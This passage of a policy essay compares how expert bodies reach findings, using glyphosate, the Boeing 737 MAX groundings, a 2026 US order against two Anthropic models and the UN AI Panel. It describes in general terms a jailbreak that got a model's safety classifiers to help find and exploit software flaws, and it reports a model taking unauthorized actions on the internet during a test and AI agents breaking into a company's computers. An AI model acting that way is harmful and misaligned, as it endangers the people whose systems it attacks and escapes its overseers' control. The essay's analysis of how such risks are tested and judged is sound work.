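Suppose 200 criminals a year would use a model to attack companies, and it would raise their success rate from 1% to 3%. If each success does $50 million of damage, releasing the model adds four successful attacks and $200 million of harm a year. If safeguards stop nine in ten of the criminals from using the model, the extra harm falls to $20 million, even though the model's ability is the same.

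Suppose an assessment body reports only that the model is "dangerous." The lab can reply that its safeguards will stop nearly all misuse, which may be true but doesn't refute a finding about what the model can do. A campaigner can cite the same report as proof that release would be a disaster, which the body has not shown. Each can accuse the other of ignoring the science. Much the same happened with glyphosate. People who feared it cited IARC as if it had measured their risk, and its defenders cited the FAO/WHO panel's conclusion about diet as if it had disproved the hazard.

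IARC bears some of the blame for this. In 2015 it explained that it had classified glyphosate by hazard, but it published the glyphosate volume in a series on the "Evaluation of Carcinogenic Risks to Humans." It did not change "Risks" to "Hazards" in the title until 2019.

The body should also state the conditions of its tests. Testing whether a model can attack a network with special tools, no safeguards and unlimited attempts is a bit like giving a mouse 1,000 milligrams of glyphosate. The result can reveal a real ability, but critics will reasonably ask whether it would matter in practice. Just as Roundup contains more than glyphosate, the product a lab sells includes more than a model. It also has safeguards that block some uses and tools that make others possible. Two bodies could reach opposite conclusions because one tested the model and the other tested the product.

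A better finding might read: "With its safeguards off and 50 attempts at each target, the model broke into 12 of 20 test networks. We have not estimated how often criminals would succeed after release." The lab could then dispute the test result or publish evidence about its safeguards, but it could not use the safeguards to deny the result. Another expert body might still disagree about what the result means, as EFSA disagreed with IARC about the mouse studies.

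## The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Europe and the United States assess pesticides separately, but they mostly accept each other's judgment that an aircraft design is safe. For decades, other countries relied especially heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees Boeing. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. On March 12, 2019, the FAA said it saw no basis for grounding the model, but regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had already grounded it.

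### How countries recognize each other's certificates

A regulator approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Each aircraft built to that design also needs its own airworthiness certificate. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries recognize the airworthiness certificates of foreign aircraft that fly in if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. When a country's own airlines want to buy a foreign design, its regulator usually issues its own type certificate through a process called validation, which relies largely on the work of the regulator in the manufacturer's country.

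The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the MAX under an agreement with the United States. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency concentrated on new features that others had pointed out and on differences between European and American rules, and it looked closely at the engines, wing spoilers and cockpit displays. But nobody had made it sufficiently clear to EASA that the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a piece of flight-control software, was new or critical to safety. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that Europe had become less and less involved in FAA-approved projects since the agreement took effect in 2011, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

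The main reason to trust the FAA was that airliners hardly ever crashed. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), gives a worldwide average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Accidents had killed one passenger on US airlines in more than ten years. Anyone can check numbers like these, but they are imperfect evidence about certification because they also reflect good pilots and maintenance.

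Trusting the FAA also saved other regulators a lot of work. When EASA reviewed the MAX itself, the review took about 20 experts about 20 months (EASA 2020), or some 33 years of expert labor for one aircraft family. Few countries could do that for every model their airlines fly.

### How the FAA delegated checking to Boeing

The FAA authorizes employees of a manufacturer to do much of the work of checking whether a design meets the rules. They stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to act for the FAA. Most aviation regulators delegate work in a similar way, partly to get access to more experts. JATR counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's delegated organization and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. It later delegated more, including safety documents on MCAS that it had meant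 to review itself.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. The software brought the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface on the tail. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed turns, but later extended it to low speeds and raised the maximum tilt per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single faulty sensor could therefore make it push the nose down when the plane was flying normally.

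Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved only

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which pilots could easily correct. But the FAA had written the guidance behind the four seconds for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong, and JATR found no studies that supported it. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, long enough for MCAS to reach its 2.5-degree limit, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

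Boeing's probability estimates also depended on a generous assumption. Boeing had to show that failures it rated "hazardous" had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour. JATR found that Boeing had assumed only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flying conditions when MCAS failed. With the failure rate multiplied by that chance, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would pass. JATR thought the FAA had published the 1-in-1,000 figure to help choose test flights, not for this kind of calculation.

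### From the first crash to the American order

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond, and EASA adopted it the same day. In December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing did not fix the software, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

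Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, after another sensor failure, killing 157 people. The next day, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the MAX, and Indonesia and Ethiopia also grounded it. EASA followed on March 12, citing technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other regulator had given it data that would justify doing so. Canada banned the MAX on March 13, and the United States did the same later that day, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking.

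The FAA could reasonably want evidence of a common cause, but the crashes alone were already strong evidence of a problem. Suppose that the MAX had made 500,000 flights, which is roughly right, and was as safe as the average airliner, with one fatal crash per 2.5 million flights. We would then expect 0.2 crashes, and the probability of two or more would be

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.8%.

Suppose also that a regulator had put the chance that the design was dangerous at only 2%, and that a dangerous design would average two crashes in 500,000 flights. A dangerous design would then have a 59% chance of two or more crashes, about 34 times the chance for a safe one. By the odds rule for warnings, the regulator should raise its estimate from 2% to 41%. The FAA had even more reason to worry because it knew that MCAS had played a part in the first crash.

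### What the inquiries found

The FAA set up the JATR panel with NASA and nine foreign regulators, including China's, Indonesia's and the EU's. The panel found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for an older 737. Boeing had not updated some of its plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. Some FAA staff may have heard briefings on the software, but they could not have learned from the certification documents which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA group that set training requirements did not fully understand it.

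JATR also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA. They had to try to solve problems inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA's experts. The panel believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The House committee's Democratic staff were harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight" and accusing the FAA of regulatory capture, or serving the industry it was supposed to regulate. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the causes they identified. Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had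 deceived the FAA's training group about the software.

JATR thought that even extensive delegation need not make aircraft less safe if the regulator stays closely involved. EASA's experience partly supports this, because EASA had not delegated its own validation to Boeing but still overlooked the danger of MCAS. Missing information was at least as serious a problem as the number of reviewers Boeing employed. More FAA engineers would have helped only if Boeing had told them about the changes to MCAS or they had looked for themselves.

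Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the original certification had complied with the rules, which would mean the rules were inadequate. JATR similarly warned that complying with every regulation does not guarantee safety in complex systems.

### Europe's separate review

| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Approved its return |
|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
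| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |

Regulators approved the MAX's return in the reverse of the order in which they had grounded it. On April 1, 2019, EASA told the FAA that it would do its own check of the changes to MCAS and also review the rest of the flight controls for similar weaknesses. Ky later said that EASA had run its own flight and simulator tests and "did not rely on others to do this for us." This was true except in one failure test, where EASA relied partly on other regulators' results because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

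When EASA's pilots tested various failures in the simulator, the results sometimes differed from those in Boeing's documents. The return-to-service review also found that damage to one bundle of wires could move the stabilizer without a command, a risk the original certification should have ruled out. EASA concluded that the faulty methods behind MCAS "were not an isolated case."

EASA still reached the same main conclusion as the FAA, that the modified aircraft was safe, but it added some restrictions of its own. For example, it barred the MAX from a type of high-precision approach because Boeing had not properly tested how sensor failures would affect it. It also got Boeing to agree to make the angle-of-attack readings more reliable on the next version, the MAX 10, and then to refit older aircraft. EASA's approval was worth more as evidence than its 2017 validation because this time it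 had looked for problems that nobody had pointed out.

### Whether China acted for political reasons

China had political reasons to ground the MAX. It was in a trade war with the United States, and its state-owned manufacturer COMAC was developing the C919 to compete with the 737. But Chinese airlines had nearly 100 MAX aircraft, more than any other country's, so grounding the model was expensive. Indonesia and Ethiopia acted just as quickly and had no competing airliner to promote. China's stated reason was that the two crashes were similar, and this turned out to be correct.

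Politics may explain more of China's delay in letting the aircraft return. Its regulator had taken part in JATR and approved the technical changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023. Reduced demand during the pandemic may account for some of the wait. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China reportedly told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing aircraft, so it was at least willing to use orders as leverage. But this later behavior is weak evidence about why China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash.

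### How much trust had returned by 2026

The FAA itself had to regain confidence in Boeing. It took away the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and returned some of it in September 2025 (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*). After an eight-month safety review (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*), Boeing could again issue the certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft from July 20, 2026. These certificates cover individual aircraft, so the change shows more confidence in Boeing's factories than in its designs.

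Other regulators again follow the FAA in much routine work. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9, the FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day and EASA immediately adopted the FAA's directive. This was an easy decision for EASA because no EU airline flew the affected version. In June 2026, the two agencies agreed to streamline approvals, mainly for new kinds of aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

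Boeing disclosed on September 26, 2026 that a software fault could keep pilots from using automated guidance in a particular landing situation, and two days later the FAA put off certifying the 737 MAX 10 (The Straits Times' *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue* (2026)). The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* reports that the Canadian airline WestJet told Boeing about the fault after a test flight in November 2024, but that Boeing did not tell other customers for nearly two years. The fault seems much less dangerous than MCAS, but Boeing had once again known about a problem long before most of its customers did.

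The FAA decided in early October that the fault was acceptable because pilots remain in control when it occurs (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*). On October 20 it certified the MAX 10, which also triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet (Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The matter remained open in Europe because EASA had arranged in 2021 to check several of Boeing's promised improvements when it validated the MAX 10.

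Foreign regulators also have a new reason to worry about pressure on the FAA. The German article *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy wants faster certification and warned that otherwise "China will beat us." If certification speeds up, foreign regulators may struggle to tell whether the FAA has become more efficient or less careful.

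### Why one flaw outweighed a long record

Track-record theory explains well why EASA adopted the FAA's directive within hours in November 2018, and it predicts the loss of trust after a conspicuous mistake. But if regulators had only counted successes and failures, one dangerous design among dozens of safe ones would have made little difference to their trust.

The FAA's record mattered as evidence of how the agency worked, so it would be weaker evidence if the agency's methods had since changed. Most of the aircraft behind that record were older designs, whereas Boeing's delegated organization dated only from 2009. Once other regulators learned that the FAA had not understood MCAS, they had good reason to doubt that its record still applied. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called JATR's findings a blow to the FAA's long-established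 primacy.

Regulators grounded the MAX before any of these findings, so they must have been responding to the crashes. The groundings fit the expertise theory badly, because regulators with far fewer specialists than the FAA refused to wait for the FAA. The MAX's return fits the procedural theory no better. The FAA gave nine foreign regulators seats on JATR, but Europe still insisted on its own tests and China waited another year. However, JATR had no role in the decision to let the aircraft fly again, so the foreign regulators' participation was limited.

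The order of the groundings also fits the suspicion that regulators protect their own industries. The United States had the most to lose and was among the last to act, while Europe, home to Boeing's main rival, Airbus, acted earlier. But Europe approved the MAX's return only ten weeks after the United States did, and a regulator trying to protect Airbus would probably have waited longer.

### Findings that rest on a developer's own tests

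An AI assessment body that works mainly from a lab's test results is in much the same position as EASA in 2017. The UN AI Panel, for example, depends on developers for much of its evidence. Adding reviewers doesn't help find dangers that are missing from the lab's documents. Suppose 10% of a model's dangerous capabilities are missing, and each reviewer independently catches 70% of those that are in the documents. One reviewer will miss 37% of the dangers, three will miss about 12%, and a hundred will still miss the 10% that were left out.

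To find the rest, someone has to test the model without relying on the lab to decide what to test. The body may not have to repeat every test. EASA's simulator sessions covered only some of the possible failures, but the discrepancies they revealed were enough to cast doubt on Boeing's methods.

The body also needs to know when a lab changes a model. MCAS was fairly harmless when Boeing first designed it but became dangerous when Boeing expanded it. Labs similarly retrain models and give them new tools after testing them, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next. JATR recommended that Boeing's delegated engineers be able to talk to the FAA's experts without fear of reprisal. Staff who test models inside a lab may likewise be the first to notice that an earlier finding is out of date.

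If an assessment body endorses a lab's test results and they prove wrong, the body's reputation will suffer even if the lab misled it, as the FAA's did. It can limit the damage by reporting its own findings separately from those it took from the lab.

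## The United States order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

Aviation regulators disagreed about the 737 MAX, but each had a recognized right to decide what could fly in its own airspace. When the US government and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about whether an AI model was safe to offer the public, no institution had a recognized role in deciding who was right. Anthropic shut down two models for all customers worldwide because the government could punish it, though the company publicly rejected the government's reason.

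### From release to shutdown in three days

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organizations that defend computer systems, and made Fable 5 available to everyone. One of Fable 5's main protections was a set of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

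A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past such protections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The model was still available at 5:21 that afternoon, when a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt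 criminal and civil penalties," according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The US government and Anthropic were already on bad terms. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had wanted to keep the Pentagon from using them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk," a designation the company is challenging in court. Many people therefore suspected that the June order was a punishment.

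### A novel use of export law

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner in the United States. The department can impose this requirement privately through an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never as broadly as in the Anthropic order.

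Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

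Both grounds are open to challenge. Fable 5's customers sent requests to the model over the internet and never received a copy of it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. It is also unclear why a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence would require a license for every foreigner. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later.

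### What the bypass opened up

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It later reported tests in which three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

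The government never published its reasons. Bloomberg's reporters saw the letter and found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick did cite the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. The fullest account of the government's side comes from unnamed officials. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users of Fable 5 the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. A senior official also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response to the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

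Both sides agreed that Mythos-class models were dangerous in the wrong hands, as Anthropic itself had been warning. They disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards blocked access to its dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic's tests only partly answer that question. The tests show that weaker models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but Fable 5 might have done much more with the same technique on harder targets.

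The way to find out is to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models cannot. Suppose testers tried it on 20 such flaws and it failed every time. If the technique really worked 14% of the time, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be

0.86²⁰ ≈ 4.9%,

so the testers could be fairly confident that it opened up only a small part of the model's ability. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

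Most outside experts who spoke up took Anthropic's side. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that it had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it," according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They knew the field well, but some were also customers who wanted the product back, and they may not have seen Amazon's report. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote in an X post quoted by Kahn that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to the company, arguing that "if you describe your product as a munition," a government eventually believes you.

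### The part played by the government's own testers

In July a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. When members asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler would not confirm it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing center.

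Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards Fable 5 had at launch and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. These judgments are awkward for the government, but they do not prove that the order was a mistake, because very strong safeguards can still have one serious hole. The public also knows of them only through Anthropic and people close to it. CAISI could have settled much of the argument by publishing what it had found about the bypass and when.

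A later independent test broadly supports Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. FAR.AI published these results at the end of July, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards, so they show little about how well the safeguards worked in June.

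Another disclosure made the underlying model look more dangerous. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its safeguards. The incident does not vindicate the order, which was about people getting around Fable 5's safeguards rather than a model misbehaving by itself.

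### How Anthropic got its models back

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organizations.

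By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right about the bypass, the new classifier added very little safety. It was useful mainly if the technique would also have worked on harder targets.

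Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company staff to help them. It said it would report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide computing power for joint research and work toward a voluntary industry standard. It described these promises as a mix of existing work and new proposals. They may not have been formal conditions, but Anthropic had strong reasons to make them while it could not sell its newest product.

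Lutnick explained the withdrawal by citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" let the government maintain that the models had been too risky on June 12 and that the new safeguards had made them safe enough, while still letting Anthropic maintain that they had never been too risky.

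### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Anthropic then proposed a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. In the Anthropic draft, ratings run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. Here is a rough application to the Amazon case:

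| Criterion | What it measures | If Anthropic was right | If the officials were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, because weaker models could do the same | At or near the top |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works on | Low | High |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack | Fairly high, because the prompt was simple | High |
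| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Low while it stayed private, unless others could easily guess it | The same |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the process at CJS-0, the bottom of the scale, whatever the other scores would have been. An assessor can raise the final rating if the formula seems to understate the danger, but can't lower it. So the bypass would have rated CJS-0 if Anthropic was right, and probably near the top of the scale if the officials were right. Using the scale could not have settled who was right, but it would have made clear that they should test capability gain first.

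Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell just before it became public in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw one product, since withdrawing it does little good if attackers can use another. But it could go badly wrong if every lab relied on it. If five labs released equally capable models with weak safeguards, each could point to the other four and score its own jailbreaks at zero, even though attackers would be much better off than if none of the models had been released. Someone therefore has to track what attackers can already do with the available models, as well as what each jailbreak adds.

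Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scoring criteria just after losing access to its own product, and its own case gets the lowest possible score. The criteria may still be sound, but this is a good reason to have someone else apply them. The company has opened a channel for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel because researchers need not sign a secrecy agreement and can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing and covers only hacking, and most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

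By November the idea had spread beyond one company. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that several leading labs founded, proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal still comes from the companies whose products it would grade, and it is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate ordinary software flaws.

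### Why Anthropic obeyed without believing

In the invented lab's decision, a penalty can change what the lab does without changing its estimate of the danger. Something very close to this happened on June 12. Officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down, and the model stayed up. Hours later they added a legal order and the threat of prosecution. Anthropic took the model down that evening but announced that it disagreed, so it complied without deferring to the officials' judgment. The comparison is imperfect because the company may have needed more than 90 minutes to consider the request, but its public statement leaves little doubt about what it believed.

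Procedural theory explains Anthropic's objection well. The company said that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The process behind this order met none of those standards. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence, and Kessler confirmed that other departments had not given the order the formal review they give export license applications. Members of Congress with no product to sell made similar complaints, which matters because a company might object to the procedure behind any order that costs it money. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the government making policy through private letters to individual companies.

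The expertise theory predicts that Anthropic would trust its own judgment about its own model unless the government had information the company lacked. The government may well have had such information, for example about foreign spies' interest in the models, but it did not share this with Anthropic. It also spoke through the Commerce Secretary rather than through CAISI, whose researchers Anthropic had worked with for nearly two years and whose later praise it cited. A signed technical report from CAISI might have persuaded the company, or at least forced it to respond to specific results.

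Track-record theory is harder to apply here. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, so there was no record to trust. The closest thing to one was the government's reported approval of Fable 5 before its release, which it in effect reversed within three days.

The government did not defer to Anthropic either. The company's evidence about weaker models was available from the first evening, but the controls lasted 18 days, until there was a new safeguard to cite.

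The order also affected companies that had not received it. According to Mayer Brown, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners on June 26, at the government's request. Such cooperation was supposed to be voluntary under an executive order Trump signed on June 2. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. A lab that follows the voluntary process after hearing this may do so because it trusts the government's testers or because it fears an order like Anthropic's.

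### The case for secrecy and speed

The government had good reasons to move quickly. If the bypass did open up Mythos 5's abilities, criminals and spies could have started using it at any time, and a shutdown is much easier to reverse than an attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real bypass would cause $1 billion of harm if Fable 5 stayed up, and that shutting the model down costs Anthropic and its customers $20 million a day. A two-day shutdown would cost $40 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the bypass is real is above 4%. An 18-day shutdown would cost $360 million, so the chance would have to be above 36%. Two days of testing should have moved the estimate of that chance well up or well down. The need for speed therefore justifies issuing an order on thin evidence much better than it justifies keeping the order in place without better evidence.

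There are also good reasons to keep the technique secret. Publishing a working jailbreak before anyone has fixed it helps attackers, and even on Anthropic's scale a technique is less dangerous while it stays private. The government may also have had intelligence about foreign military users that it could not reveal without exposing its sources. Any international body would face the same problem.

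The US government could have described the bypass in general terms without revealing how to reproduce it, as Anthropic did the same night. WHO had published its reasons when it declared the equally urgent Ebola emergency in May. The government could also have given Anthropic the technical details, since the company already had the model and was the only one that could fix it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House later decided to keep its testing framework private. That decision is harder to defend than keeping a jailbreak secret, because it leaves outsiders unable to tell what might prompt the next order.

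### Whether an international finding would have changed anything

An international body would have had trouble getting started. The government acted three days after the release, and WHO, the fastest of the international bodies considered so far, took two days to declare the Ebola emergency even though it already had laboratory results. The order also barred every foreign national from both models, so an international team would presumably have needed a Commerce Department license before it could check whether the department was right. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and its non-American staff would have faced the same obstacle.

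If an international body had nevertheless tested the bypass within a few days and found it minor, the finding would have strengthened Anthropic's case. But officials could have replied that foreigners had not seen the intelligence and should not judge American security. An administration that had just withdrawn from WHO and the IPCC would probably have found that reply easy to give.

A finding that the bypass was serious would probably have mattered more to Anthropic. The company had already invited outside testers, including a foreign government's institute, and had publicly accepted that unsafe models should be blocked. It would have struggled to dismiss a body with no part in its feud with the administration. Even then, it would probably have asked for the test results and tried to reproduce them, so any change of mind after that would have come from the evidence rather than from deference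 to the body.

An outside body could have helped most by preparing before June. If it had already measured what weaker models could do, and both sides had accepted its method for rating jailbreaks, it could have tested the bypass on harder targets while Fable 5 was briefly offline. The government could still have ignored the result, but it would have had to explain why.

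## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and its first findings

When the US government and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026, they had no referee that both recognized. Four months earlier, the United Nations had appointed the UN AI Panel to tell every government what scientists know about AI. The Panel cannot test a model or order anyone to withdraw one, and the United States voted against appointing it. By the end of September, the Panel had published a broad survey of AI and a brief on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's computers. An AI agent is a system that acts to pursue a goal, for example by running code or browsing the web, with little human direction.

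### How governments created the Panel

The UN General Assembly created the Panel with resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on August 26, 2025. The resolution also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where the Panel presents a report each year. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 applications arrived from over 140 countries for 40 seats. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list that balanced expertise with region, sex and discipline. No country may have more than two members. The United States and China have two each, the same as Germany, although American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models.

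On February 12, 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favor and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. Ukraine supported having a panel but objected to the Russian member because of his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

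The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer also reports that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it was concerned about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

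The Panel cannot regulate anything, so the fear of regulation seems misplaced. But Codex food standards were also voluntary until trade agreements gave them legal force, so a government might reasonably worry about how others will use the findings. The complaint about transparency is also partly justified. The selection criteria are public, but outsiders cannot tell how the three UN bodies that reviewed the applications weighed expertise against geography.

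The United States objected before the Panel had made any findings, so it was rejecting the Panel's authority to judge rather than its science. Having two Americans on the Panel did not change its position. This is only weak evidence against the procedural theory, because the two serve as individuals and do not represent their government.

### What the Panel may do, and who can overrule it

The Panel reviews research by others. It can publish briefs on subjects it chooses and consult outside experts informally. It cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy, and it has no right to enter a lab, test a model or demand records.

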